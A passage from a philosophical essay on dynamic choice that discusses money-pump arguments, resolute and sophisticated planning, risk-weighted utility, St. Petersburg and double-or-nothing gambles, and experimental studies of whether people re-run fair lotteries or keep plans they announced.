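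The paper also argues that the five have received more help than they could ever repay, and that their debt to the victims keeps growing. These arguments depend on both how many people have died and whom they died for. If five different people had replaced the original group after the first pull, the paper's discount would not apply, although the same person would be dead. Neither a fixed limit on deaths nor a rule that ignores the past can explain this difference.

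Others conclude from the same deaths that we must finish the rescue, so that the victims did not die in vain. This is Kelly's idea of redemption, but here it requires putting someone new at risk. The next person on the loop can reasonably ask why he should risk his life to give meaning to someone else's death.

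## Whether a foreseeable loss shows a preference to be irrational

The mother can defend each re-run by itself, so the case against her rests on their total cost. She can foresee that she will pay for something she could have had for free. Supporters of expected utility theory take this as evidence against her preference for the toss, while supporters of resolute choice blame only the way she makes her later choices.

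### From the loss to the preference

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) states the case against such preferences in a general form. It considers an agent that breaks a rule, such as the independence axiom, but is otherwise rational. Gustafsson concludes that breaking the rule is irrational if there is a possible situation in which this agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance every offer it would get.

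The oldest example, from 1955, uses circular preferences like Alex's. You have a contract as a full professor at $5,000. You prefer it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and you prefer that to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But you prefer the assistant professorship to your own contract because it pays so much more. The dean charges you $20 for each exchange and gives you the assistant's contract, then the associate's, then the one you started with.

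This works only if you don't look ahead. If you know about all three offers, you can predict that you would accept the last one. Accepting the second would therefore lead you back to the full professorship with less money, which you like less than being an assistant professor. So you buy the first exchange and stop, with a contract you prefer to your original one.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a scheme that works even on people who look ahead. In the dean's office it would go like this:

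1. You can pay $20 to keep the full professorship, which ends the matter.
2. If you refuse, you can take the associate professorship, which also ends the matter.
3. If you refuse again, you choose between the assistant professorship and the full professorship, both free.

You would become an assistant professor at the third step, so at the second you would take the associate's post, which you prefer. If you refuse to pay at the first step, then, you will end up as an associate professor, and you would rather pay $20 and stay a full professor. You could have remained a full professor for nothing by refusing the first two offers and choosing that post at the third step. Gustafsson extends the scheme until the payment is more than $1 million.

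Ordinary backward induction assumes that you would choose rationally even at a node you could reach only by a mistake, which is a strange thing to be sure of. Here, each choice that backward induction recommends ends the sequence of choices, so the argument requires you to trust your later judgement only as long as you have made no mistake.

The same approach works against violations of independence. Suppose the mother will toss a coin and can toss again for free if Abigail wins. A neighbour offers to make the first result final for 25 cents. The mother knows that she would toss again if Abigail won, which would give Benjamin three chances in four. By the measure of fairness used earlier, that is worth 50 cents less to her than a fair toss, so she pays the neighbour. However the coin lands, she is 25 cents poorer than if she had refused the offer and kept the first result.

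Yet Gustafsson does not conclude that the mother is irrational. Much as Broome does, he counts a treat that Abigail wins fairly as a different outcome from one she gets unfairly, so the mother doesn't have the preferences that the scheme exploits. He does not excuse the Allais preferences in this way. Like Broome's test, the money-pump argument therefore depends on a prior judgement about what people may reasonably care about.

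### Can a resolute agent escape?

A resolute agent refuses the neighbour's offer, tosses once and keeps the result, so it never pays. Gustafsson replies that this stops sounding plausible once someone explains how the agent keeps to its plan. He finds six explanations and rejects them all.

| Kind of resoluteness | How the agent keeps its plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It acts against its preference | Acting against one's overall preference is irrational |
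| Revision | It changes its preference to suit the plan | If it has to change its preferences to escape, the original ones were at fault |
| Constraint | It becomes unable to leave the plan | Planning doesn't remove that ability, and a real restraint would be a further option in the tree |
| Second-order | It has a stronger wish to be steadfast | That wish is already part of its overall preferences |
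| Fine-grained | It counts keeping the plan as part of the outcome | It is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake |
| Conservative | It keeps the plan unless it prefers to leave | This doesn't help when it does prefer to leave |

The objection to revision is persuasive against people with circular preferences, because they have to give up the circularity, but less so against Machina's mother, who ranks whole decision trees from the start and so has nothing to revise. The objection to acting against one's preference assumes that the agent's current comparison of the remaining options includes everything that matters, which McClennen denied.

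In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) rely on a similar assumption about the past. They argue against anyone who cares whether the evidence about a bet is clear. Suppose you prefer betting on heads in a coin toss to betting that there is life on other planets, and prefer betting on tails to betting that there is none. You are about to learn whether the two answers "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and there is life, or it landed tails and there is none.

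If they match, heads and life win together, so you are indifferent between those bets, and likewise between tails and no life. If they don't match, heads wins exactly when no life does, and tails wins exactly when life does. So if you still prefer heads to life, you must prefer no life to tails, which reverses your original preference between those two. If you no longer prefer heads to life, you have lost that original preference instead. In both cases, you now have a preference between two bets that you would not have after either answer. Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal and argue that it always exposes the agent to a money pump. The mother's change of preference after the toss is a simple example.

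The proof assumes that once you have learned something, the results you would have had if it were false no longer matter. Elga and Gustafsson illustrate this with a lottery. If you know that the winning number is 5 or 18, you can compare two tickets by looking only at what they pay on those numbers. The assumption is convincing for lottery tickets, but Machina's mother rejects it in her own case because she thinks Benjamin's lost chance still counts.

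Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects an earlier step in the argument. He thinks your only options at any time are the decisions you can make then. You never decide on a whole series of actions, so the series can't be rational or irrational, and its bad result doesn't show that your preferences are irrational. Hedden has also compared the victim of a money pump to two people who each act rationally but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

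Gustafsson answers that the two people want different things, whereas the victim has the same preferences throughout and should be able to cooperate with itself. He adds that the fault lies in your preferences rather than in any single choice, since paying the dean $20 at the first step is sensible given those preferences. This is a good answer for circular preferences, where the agent's later selves rank the same contracts in the same way. Hedden can still reply that rationality doesn't require successive selves to do well as a group, but then even the professor's endless payments would be no evidence that his preferences are irrational.

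### Risk-weighted preferences

The philosopher Lara Buchak designed a theory of rational choice that permits the Allais preferences. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma explains the theory with a story from the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused the bet but said he would accept a hundred of them, since he would then be almost certain to come out ahead.

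An expected-utility agent that would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth it might reach must also refuse a series of 100 such bets. It would refuse the last bet however the first 99 turned out, so it prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, it prefers 98 to 99, and so on, so it prefers no bets to 100.

Buchak's theory adds a function *r* that shows how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better. Order the results from worst to best, with utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ. The value of the gamble is

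*u*₁ + *r*(chance of at least the second result) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(chance of at least the third) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

If *r*(*x*) = *x*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have *r*(*x*) = *x*², which gives an even chance a weight of a quarter. If the colleague weights chances this way and values each dollar equally, one bet is worth −100 + ¼ × 300 = −$25 to him.

| Bets taken together | Average gain | Risk-weighted value |
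|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25.00 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $4,004.56 |

So the colleague's answers fit the theory. But suppose he is offered one bet a day for a hundred days. If he is sophisticated, he knows he will refuse the last bet, so he treats each earlier bet as if it stood alone and refuses it too. He misses an almost certain gain, and would pay up to $4,004.56 at the start to force himself to accept every bet. If he is resolute, he accepts them all without having to force himself.

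Thoma argues that resoluteness then defeats the purpose of the theory. Everyone faces small risks all the time, such as taking an unreliable train or trying a new restaurant. A resolute agent that considers them all together will take almost exactly the risks that an expected-utility agent takes, because the risk-weighted value of each gamble approaches its expected utility as the number of gambles grows. Samuelson's colleague could therefore refuse the single bet only if he ignored the other risks in his life.

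Buchak's supporters could allow the agent to consider his choices one at a time, or not to be resolute. Thoma replies that the agent could then accept every bet, refuse every bet or accept only some, all with the same *r*. Buchak's theory would give him little guidance, and *r* would no longer describe a settled attitude to risk. Thoma regards returning to expected utility theory as one way out, even though much ordinary caution would then count as irrational.

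Her argument is strongest for small stakes. Few people get a hundred chances at $5 million, so a resolute agent could still have something like the Allais preferences about a rare and very large prize. As Thoma points out, the colleague can also avoid a certain loss without being resolute, by refusing the bets and not paying to bind himself.

### Turning down free information

The colleague may also pay to avoid hearing free news. Suppose he has already taken two of the bets, will learn their results tonight, and may take a third. If he decides before hearing the results, he compares three bets, together worth $9.38 to him, with two, together worth −$12.50, and he takes the third. If he hears the results first, he values the third bet on its own, at −$25, and refuses it whatever the results are. He would therefore pay almost $22 to delay hearing the results until he has decided.

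The news contains no information about the third bet. If he pays $1 to avoid hearing the news, he ends up $1 poorer than if he had heard it and taken the bet anyway. An expected-utility agent has no reason to pay, because it can still make the choice it would have made without the news, and it changes that choice only when doing so raises its expected utility.

A resolute colleague doesn't need to pay either. The news helps him, because his best plan is to take the third bet unless he has won both of the others. At the start, this plan is worth $10.94 to him, compared with $9.38 for taking the third bet regardless.

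On Buchak's theory, a sophisticated agent is right to avoid the news, since hearing it leads to a gamble the agent likes less. Thoma notes that the philosopher R. A. Briggs takes such agents' losses as a sign of irrationality, while Buchak has argued that they need not be. Bradley and Stefánsson also deny that an aversion to information shows irrationality when it comes from caring about how chances are spread. Their defence suits the mother, but it is harder to extend to the colleague, who faces the same third bet before and after the news.

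### A re-run that expected utility recommends every time

Expected utility theory has a problem of its own with re-runs, in the exception mentioned earlier for gambles of infinite value. In the St. Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ, the agent wins 2ⁿ units of utility. The prizes are in utility, so the agent can't reply that extra money matters less to the rich. The expected utility is

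½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … ,

which is infinite. But every prize is finite. Whatever the agent has won, it should therefore pay 1 unit to exchange its prize for a fresh play. It should do so even after winning 2²⁰, or about a million units, although the chance that the fresh play will pay more is less than one in a million.

Before either play, the agent can compare the result of the first with the result of the second minus a fee of 1. Both have infinite expected utility, so that doesn't settle which is better. But the two plays have the same chance of each prize, and only the second has a fee. The first is therefore at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and for some amounts it is more likely, so the agent should prefer it.

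So it plans to keep whatever it wins, but abandons that plan whatever the result. It learns nothing that the plan did not cover, and its utility function stays the same, so it is dynamically inconsistent in the same sense as the mother. If it foresees this, it will give up half a unit beforehand to have the re-run cancelled. It then has the first result minus half a unit, when it could have kept the whole result.

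The problem disappears if the largest prize is 2⁴⁰. The first 39 prizes add 1 each to the expected utility, and the last, which the agent now wins with probability 2⁻³⁹, adds 2. The gamble is therefore worth 41, and a re-run at a price of 1 is worth 40. If there is only one offer, the agent accepts it after winning 32 or less and refuses it after winning 64 or more. It would also have planned to do this:

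| Plan before the first play | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Keep every result | 41 |
| Re-run every result | 40 |
| Re-run only results of 32 or less | 74.75 |

The agent can still behave strangely. With unlimited offers, its best plan at the start is to keep playing until it wins the top prize, which takes about 550 billion plays on average and costs half of what it wins. But the agent still prefers this plan at every later node.

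Gustafsson's argument requires only a *possible* situation in which the agent loses, so the uncapped St. Petersburg gamble doesn't have to be realistic. No actual seller could pay all its prizes, and doubling the limit on what a seller can pay adds only 1 to the gamble's value. But anyone who excludes the gamble as unrealistic has to explain why the professor's obliging dean is realistic enough.

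### Double or nothing

An agent can also accept a series of gambles that will almost certainly ruin it, even if each gamble has a finite value. Suppose it values each unit equally and can repeatedly stake everything it has, with a 0.51 probability of doubling it and a 0.49 probability of losing it all. It then values each round at 1.02 times what it has. Ten rounds return 1.02¹⁰ = 1.22 times the original stake on average, but the agent's chance of winning all ten and ending with 1,024 times that stake is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%.

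That plan is alarming but consistent. If there are exactly ten rounds, the agent prefers at the start to play them all, and after each win it still prefers to play the rest. The same is true of a hundred rounds or a million. The agent will almost certainly lose everything, but it accepts this risk for a small chance of an enormous prize.

If there is no last round, the agent has no best plan. A plan to stop after *n* wins is worth 1.02ⁿ times the stake, so a plan to stop one round later is always better. A plan never to stop is worth nothing, because the chance of surviving shrinks towards zero. Whatever stopping point the agent plans, it will want another round when it gets there. If it always plays that round, it is certain to lose everything.

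Gustafsson discusses a similar series that doesn't involve chance. A trader offers you more and more money, and you can stop at any time and keep what you have. But if you accept every offer, you must return it all and pay a penalty. He argues that you can't be rationally required to accept every offer. If you were, you could predict at the start that you would never stop and would end up paying the penalty, so you should refuse the first offer. This argument leaves open when you should stop. Gustafsson tentatively suggests refusing the first offer, because you would have no reason to respect an arbitrary stopping point when you reached it.

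You would then miss a certain gain. Gustafsson accepts this, because he counts only exploitation as evidence of irrationality, and in an infinite series even someone with sensible preferences has to miss some gain. But the distinction doesn't help the St. Petersburg agent, which faces at most two choices and pays for a result it could have kept.

### Bounded utility and binding

One remedy for both problems is to assume an upper limit on how good anything can be for the agent. Every gamble then has a finite expected utility, so at least one of its results is as good as a fresh play. The agent also stops playing double or nothing once its winnings are worth more than 51% of the maximum, if not sooner, because another round can't be worth more than that.

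Such an agent becomes very cautious when it is well off. If it has something worth 99% of the maximum, it will refuse any gamble with more than a 1% chance of leaving it with nothing, whatever the prize. Some people will find this as hard to accept as the endless re-runs.

There is a formal reason to accept the limit, though. Gustafsson defends expected utility theory for gambles with finitely many results and notes that extending it to infinitely many requires a further principle. If two gambles have matching branches with the same probabilities, and each branch of one is at least as good as the matching branch of the other, then the first gamble is at least as good overall. The St. Petersburg agent prefers a fresh play minus 1 to every prize, so by this principle it must find a play minus 1 at least as good as a play, which is absurd. An agent with unlimited utility therefore has to break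 the principle. The mother breaks it with just two branches, since she prefers a re-run whichever child wins but doesn't prefer the plan of always re-running.

The other remedy is to bind yourself to a plan. Gustafsson reports that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne considered an infinite series of offers like his in 2004. They claimed that if you can't bind yourself to a plan or influence your later choices, you are required to accept every offer and take the loss. On this view, the loss comes from being unable to bind yourself, and your preferences may be reasonable.

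Free binding works well for the St. Petersburg agent, because it can commit to keeping the first result. If the agent has to pay for binding, it suffers a smaller version of the loss it wanted to avoid. In double or nothing, any stopping point is better than none, but there is still no best one. Stopping at random doesn't help either. If the agent binds itself to a 1% chance of stopping before each round, it will eventually stop or lose. But its expected return is infinite, since each round multiplies the stake by 1.02 on average and the agent goes on 99% of the time. Once it has stopped and seen its winnings, it would pay to start again.

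If a foreseeable loss is enough to condemn a preference, supporters of expected utility theory must reject unlimited utility as well as the mother's preference for the toss. If they say instead that the St. Petersburg agent should just bind itself or keep its plan, they must let the mother do the same. They may object that she can lose money with a single coin, while their agent is in danger only from a gamble that nobody can offer. That is a good practical reason to worry more about her, but it treats the money pump as a measure of risk. Gustafsson meant it as a test of rationality, which an agent would fail by losing even one cent.

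Avoiding certain losses isn't enough to make someone an expected-utility agent either. Gustafsson imagines a person who prefers two candy bars to one, but won't accept any chance of sudden death, however small, to get the second. This preference violates the continuity axiom, which expected utility theory needs in addition to independence. Yet this person never pays for nothing, because each payment removes some real risk of dying. To call them irrational, Gustafsson has to add a principle against paying a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, and he admits it may be less plausible than the rule against paying for what one could keep for free.

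## What people do when a settled choice is reopened

Many people in the mother's position do toss again, whether or not they should. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) asked students in San Diego to divide lottery tickets for a real $10 donation between two poor families in Kenya. A computer had already assigned ten of the 20 tickets, and the student assigned the other ten. A random draw then picked the winning ticket.

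Suppose the computer gives all ten of its tickets to family A. A student who wants even chances gives all ten of hers to family B. After the draw, she learns only that one of her tickets won. Family B is now certain to get the money, just as Abigail was certain to get the treat once the coin had landed. But before the student finds out which ticket won, she may reassign her ten tickets. If she gives each family five, she re-runs the lottery by replacing B's certain win with an even chance.

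She can't do the same for B when one of the computer's tickets wins, because those tickets are fixed. Family A therefore wins whenever the computer's tickets win and half the time when hers do, which gives it a three in four chance. The matching plan for the toss was to re-run it only if Abigail won, and the mother rejected that plan because it was unfair.

The computer's tickets varied from round to round. In the four rounds that students could revise, an even split after the draw had these effects:

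| Computer's tickets (A, B) | Student's tickets for even chances (A, B) | A's overall chance if she keeps them | A's overall chance if she later splits them evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 50% | 65% |
| 3, 7 | 7, 3 | 50% | 40% |
| 9, 1 | 1, 9 | 50% | 70% |
| 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 50% | 25% |

### Most students re-ran the lottery

In one group, 71 students made four ordinary allocations, then four more that they unexpectedly had a chance to revise. They revised 68% of these, and 79% of the students revised at least one. Most revisions were to an even split. Three other groups had already made allocations both before and after a draw, but they still revised between 53% and 70% of the time.

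Across all four groups, the most common pattern by far, at 44% of cases, was to equalise the families' overall chances before the draw and split the remaining tickets evenly after it. Students equalised the overall chances and then left the allocation alone, as a resolute mother would, in only 17% of cases.

Bradley and Stefánsson thought it too pessimistic to predict that people will abandon a fair lottery once they know the result. The students in this experiment abandoned it more than half the time. But nobody had told family B that it was winning, and nobody at the table would have complained if the student changed her mind. If the mother keeps the result because Abigail has a right to what she won, the experiment leaves out much of the mother's reason for keeping it.

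Most of the students cared how they spread the chances. Someone who thinks it equally good for either family to win can pick any allocation, and a different one later, without violating expected utility theory. Andreoni and colleagues tested for this indifference by offering to enlarge the prize if the student moved all her tickets to the family she had favoured less. Students turned down an extra 10 cents in 75% of cases, and an extra $5, which would have raised the prize by half, in 47%.

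Another group, after revising their allocation, could preserve the full prize by returning to the original. In 56% of cases they kept the revised allocation, even though this reduced the prize by 10 cents. This is close to the mother paying *e* for a re-run, except that the families bear the cost.

### Planning the re-run in advance

The students might have revised their allocations because they compared the options afresh after the draw, as the naive mother does. Or they might have followed a simple rule of sharing equally whatever they can still share. Under that rule, they would make up for the computer's tickets before the draw, but split their own evenly afterwards because the computer's tickets had lost.

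Both explanations predict the same revisions, but they make different predictions about what the student would tell someone else to do if one of her tickets won, and about whether she would like to rule out a revision.

| What the student cares about | After the draw | Instructions before the draw | Offer to rule out revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances, compared afresh each time | Splits evenly | Keep the original allocation | Accepts, if she foresees revising |
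| Equal sharing of whatever she can still share | Splits evenly | Split evenly | Refuses |
| Even chances, judged from the start | Keeps the original | Keep the original allocation | Has no preference |

Andreoni and colleagues had 46 students make their allocations in the usual way, and 66% of the allocations equalised the overall chances. Before the draw, the experimenters returned to each allocation and asked what to do with the tickets if one of those tickets won. The students said to split the tickets evenly in 57% of cases, and their instructions equalised the overall chances in only 16%. The shares were nearly the same, 53% and 15%, among the students who revised their allocations after a draw.

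Most of these students planned the re-run before the draw and left the experimenters to carry it out, so they did not abandon a plan. They gave up reduction, one of the four claims that the mother can't all hold at once. They wanted even chances when they allocated the tickets in one step, but they chose a two-step plan that gave one family up to a 75% chance.

Their explanations are consistent with this. In a questionnaire at the end, one student said she had used "the same logic as I did before" when making a revision. Nobody mentioned a conflict between the two allocations.

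The students are therefore consistent over time, but their rule could still be a bad one. They may have understood that splitting the tickets would leave the overall chances uneven and thought it fair anyway, or they may not have worked out the chances. Andreoni and colleagues leave this open, although they found similar behavior in a simpler task in which students divided a sum of money and a coin flip determined whether their division counted. The mother can't be excused for not knowing the children's chances, because she has worked them out.

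### Who wanted to be bound

A sophisticated mother would pay to ban second tosses. To see whether students wanted a similar ban, Andreoni and colleagues first gave 72 of them four rounds with a surprise opportunity to revise their choices. In the next four rounds, each student could decide before the draw whether to keep that opportunity. Students ruled it out 41% of the time, asked to keep it 30% of the time, and said they didn't care 29% of the time.

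At first sight, this suggests that many students were sophisticated. But the ones who had revised most were the least likely to want a ban:

| Behavior in the first four rounds | Asked to keep the opportunity | Ruled it out |
|---|---|---|
| Twice switched from even overall chances to an even split | More than 50% | 17% |
| Never revised | 12% | More than 65% |

Students who never revised had no need for a commitment device. They may have ruled out revision just to avoid entering the same allocation twice. Those who asked to keep the opportunity to revise changed 85% of the allocations they could. They seem to have expected to make changes and wanted to be able to.

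Still, the same students revised 65% of their allocations before they could rule out revision and 37% afterwards. Students who would never have revised can't account for this fall, so some of those who had revised earlier must have ruled it out, or decided against it once they knew they would be able to revise. Andreoni and colleagues accept that a few students were trying to restrain themselves, but conclude that more were following the rule of equal sharing.

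The resolute students are harder to identify. A resolute student expects to keep her allocation, so she should not care whether she can revise it. Students who said they didn't care rarely switched from even overall chances to an even split, as a resolute student would. But a random draw took away the chance to revise from about half of them, and a student who is bored with the task will also say she doesn't care.

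Andreoni and colleagues suggest that the same change of view affects public policy. People may think it fair to give everyone a chance to buy health insurance at a fair price while healthy. Once some have declined and fallen ill, the same people may think it fair to make insurance affordable for them too. If everyone expects this, fewer will buy insurance while they are healthy. But the students had nothing at stake, and voters who pay the premiums might judge differently.

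### What people announce and what they choose

When people gamble for themselves, fairness can't explain a change of plan. In *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees*, Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues (2000) tested people on questions like the two Raiffa asked about his urn.

Participants in one experiment worked through a decision tree on a computer. At each of the first four stages, they could stop and take 4 cents or pay a cent to go on. If they went on, there was a 16% chance that the tree would end there and pay nothing. Those who got through all four stages could take 50 cents for sure or a gamble with a 50% chance of winning $1.20 and a 50% chance of having to solve 10 to 50 addition problems.

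Each participant faced this last choice in several forms:

- *Planned:* at the start of the tree, with the computer carrying out the choice if the participant got that far.
- *Final:* on reaching the last stage.
- *Isolated:* with no earlier stages at all.

If someone sticks to the plan they would have made at the start, their final choice should match their planned choice. Separability requires the final choice to match the isolated choice, since the same options remain in both.

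Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden compared these forms in 1998, giving each participant only one. Busemeyer and colleagues report that planned choices differed significantly from final ones, but final choices did not differ significantly from isolated ones. This design can't show how many individuals would have changed their choice, because the totals would stay the same if as many people became bolder as became more cautious.

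Busemeyer and colleagues therefore gave each person the same problem more than once. They also needed to know how often people change their answer to an identical question, because otherwise ordinary carelessness would look like a broken plan. This table shows how often participants' answers differed in three of the experiments:

| Choices compared | Purdue University | Indiana University | Indiana, larger stakes |
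|---|---|---|---|
| Planned and planned again | 23% | 31% | 29% |
| Final and final again | 18% | 28% | 20% |
| Isolated and isolated again | 26% | 32% | 29% |
| Final and isolated | 23% | 32% | 31% |
| Planned and final | 31% | 45% | 37% |

When asked the same question twice, people often gave different answers. Their planned and final choices differed roughly 8 to 15 percentage points more often than that. Their final and isolated choices differed about as often as two answers to the same isolated question, so going through the earlier stages seems to have made little difference to their final choices, as separability requires.

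The direction of the change differed between groups of students. In the first pair of Indiana experiments, participants took the gamble in 56% of planned choices but only 48% of final ones. At Purdue, the share rose slightly, from 62% to 67%. Busemeyer and colleagues explain these changes by proposing that people pay more attention to gains and losses as a decision gets closer. If attention to the punishment grows faster, someone who planned to gamble will take the sure 50 cents. They also allow attention to gains to grow faster in some people, so their theory predicts that planned and final choices will differ, but not in which direction.

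These results are weaker evidence about whether people keep plans than they seem. The table compares a planned choice in one round with a final choice in another, often half an hour later. In the later round, the participant had not announced a plan for that tree, so a resolute person, unlike an updateless one, had no plan to keep.

Busemeyer and colleagues also ran a version in which participants announced a plan and then made the final choice in the same round. At Purdue, the plan and the final choice differed 23% of the time, compared with 22% for two statements of the plan in the same round. At Indiana, the figures were 27% and 19%, based on only 56 pairs of planned and final choices. So the evidence that people break plans they have just announced is weak. Participants may have been resolute, or may have remembered their answer and repeated it.

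Comparing planned and final choices also doesn't distinguish naive people from sophisticated ones. The computer carried out the planned choice, so both could announce whatever they preferred at the start. When they had to make the final choice themselves, they would differ in their earlier moves. Suppose two people initially prefer to gamble at the end but will choose the sure 50 cents when they get there. The naive one pays to go on because he expects to gamble. The sophisticated one expects to take the 50 cents, and goes on only if that amount makes going on worthwhile. But in this experiment stopping paid only 4 cents, so both should usually go on, and their earlier moves would reveal little about which type they are.

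### How common the Allais choices are

The change among the Indiana students resembles what happens in one of the Allais trees, where someone plans to take a gamble but prefers the certain prize on reaching it. How many people have such preferences depends on the probabilities the experimenter chooses.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, reanalysed 81 earlier experiments on choices like Allais's. For each experiment, they took the share of people who chose as Allais expected and subtracted the share who did the reverse, taking the risk in the first choice and the safer option in the second. In the 34 experiments that used his probabilities, the difference averaged 17 percentage points. In the other 47, it averaged minus 3 points, so the reverse was slightly more common.

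Even these figures may be misleading, because people make mistakes. Suppose 100 people prefer the safer option in both choices, but mistakenly pick the riskier one 10% of the time in the first choice and 30% of the time in the second, perhaps because its options are harder to compare. Then 90 of them take the safer option in the first choice and 70 in the second, a difference of 20 points, although none of them has the Allais preferences.

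McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked 2,102 people online how large the bigger prize would have to be to make two options equally good. If people are as likely to answer too high as too low, their errors cancel out on average. One set of questions used these comparisons:

1. $27 for certain, or a 90% chance of the bigger prize.
2. $27 for certain, or a 90% chance of $27 with a 9% chance of the bigger prize.
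3. A 10% chance of $27, or a 9% chance of the bigger prize.

The second and third comparisons have the same structure as Allais's two choices. They differ only in whether the remaining 90% pays $27 or nothing. If people ask for a larger prize in the second comparison than in the third, they are more cautious when they could have $27 for certain, as Allais expected.

McGranaghan and colleagues found a small effect in Allais's direction when the risky option had a high chance of paying (90%), as it does here, and a large effect in the opposite direction when the chance was only 30%. People's answers also varied widely. Of 27 possible combinations of patterns, the most common accounted for only 15% of cases. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half the variation in people's valuations was noise.

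This weakens any defence of the Allais preferences that relies on how many people share them. Expected utility theory still fails as a description of people, because the reverse pattern also violates the independence axiom. Someone with the reverse pattern who looks only ahead will also break his plan in one of the two Allais trees.

### Liking a mixture better than its parts

The remaining comparison, between the first and second questions, is the most relevant to re-runs. The second question's risky option is a mixture of the two options in the first, with a 90% chance of getting the certain $27 and a 10% chance of playing the gamble. By the independence axiom, a mixture can't be better than both of its parts. But McGranaghan and colleagues found that, for most of the probabilities they tried, people on average liked mixtures more than the axiom allows.

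Someone who strictly prefers a mixture to both of its parts has the same problem as the mother, without any children to be fair to. Take one of the cases in the experiment, where the certain amount is $9 and the gamble has a 30% chance of $32. Suppose a man prefers the $9 to the gamble, but likes a mixture with a 90% chance of the $9 and a 10% chance of the gamble even more. A draw decides which he gets:

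- If he gets the $9, he would rather have the mixture.
- If he gets the gamble and hasn't played it yet, he would also rather have the mixture, since he ranks it above the $9 and the $9 above the gamble.

So he wants another draw whichever way the first one goes. If he is naive, he will pay for another each time someone offers one.

Gul and Lantto thought that the mother's example concerned fairness and mattered less for a theory of risk. These results suggest that the preference behind it may be common in ordinary gambles for money. But McGranaghan and colleagues never offered anyone a second draw, so we don't know whether people with this preference would pay for one. They also mixed gambles only with sure amounts, and they note that earlier direct tests with other mixtures found that some people liked mixing and others disliked it.

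### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Savage gave up the Allais preferences after he looked at the choices differently. If most people would do the same, a supporter of expected utility theory could say that their original choices were mistakes by their own standards. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested whether people would do so with 596 Cornell University students, using hypothetical retirement investments.

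In the scenario, the students chose a safe or a risky portfolio at age 35. If they chose the risky one, it rose or fell in value, and at 50 they chose again between safer and riskier options. They faced these choices in seven forms, including a full decision tree, a single choice without its history, and a list of final amounts and probabilities. Expected utility theory requires matching choices in all seven.

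The experimenters then showed each student pairs of answers that didn't match. They asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices, or whether the choices should be the same. Students could change either answer, both or neither. The students also reviewed some pairs that already matched, which let the experimenters see whether people change their answers merely because someone asks about them.

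Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, the effects were large:

- They revised mismatched answers to make them match 46% of the time, and changed matching answers only 2% of the time.
- Across all the rules tested, the share of possible inconsistencies fell from 22% at the start to 8% at the end of the second session.
- Violations of reduction fell from 26% to 9%.
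- Circular preferences fell from 38% of the possible cases to 5%.

When students in the later version of the experiment revised their answers, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. When they kept different answers, they said 57% of the time that the two situations really were different.

So most people don't defend these violations when they see them, which is a reason not to assume that people would stand by every preference they reveal in an experiment. But asking whether two choices "should be the same" suggests that they should, which puts pressure on people only when their choices differ. The fall in circular preferences is also partly a result of the method, because the experimenters asked students to rank the options, and anyone who did so no longer had circular preferences. Before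 the experiment began, more than half had said that they could imagine having them.

Reconsidering didn't lead everyone to settled preferences. Among students who faced the same amounts of money in two sessions a few weeks apart, 72.5% of initial choices were the same in both, compared with 77.7% of choices made after reconsidering.

One kind of inconsistency did not decline. In 14% of possible cases, both at the start and at the end, some students chose differently at 50 depending on whether they had earlier turned down the safe portfolio or had held the risky one without choosing it. Hammond had asked defenders of borne risk why a refused option shouldn't count as well, and for some students it may. But about as many became more cautious after refusing the safe portfolio as became bolder, so their choices follow no obvious principle.

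Benjamin and colleagues aren't consistent about which rule this exception concerns. In their introduction, they name a different rule, that a choice shouldn't depend on chance events that could have happened but didn't. The difference matters because that rule is much closer to separability as it applies to the mother. In their detailed results, however, violations of it decline along with the others. On those figures, few students who thought the matter over wanted risks they had already borne to affect their investments. Since they were investing only for themselves, we can learn little from this about whether they would let the result of a fair toss between two children stand.

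The same method could show whether the students in San Diego would stand by their re-runs. An experimenter could point out to a student that she had given the families even chances and then raised one family's chance to 75%. If she still wanted to split the tickets, she would be following her rule knowingly. If she wanted to be consistent, she would have to give up one of her two views of fairness, and pointing out the conflict would not settle which. She could leave the original allocation alone after the draw, or she could decide that overall chances don't matter and split her tickets evenly from the start.
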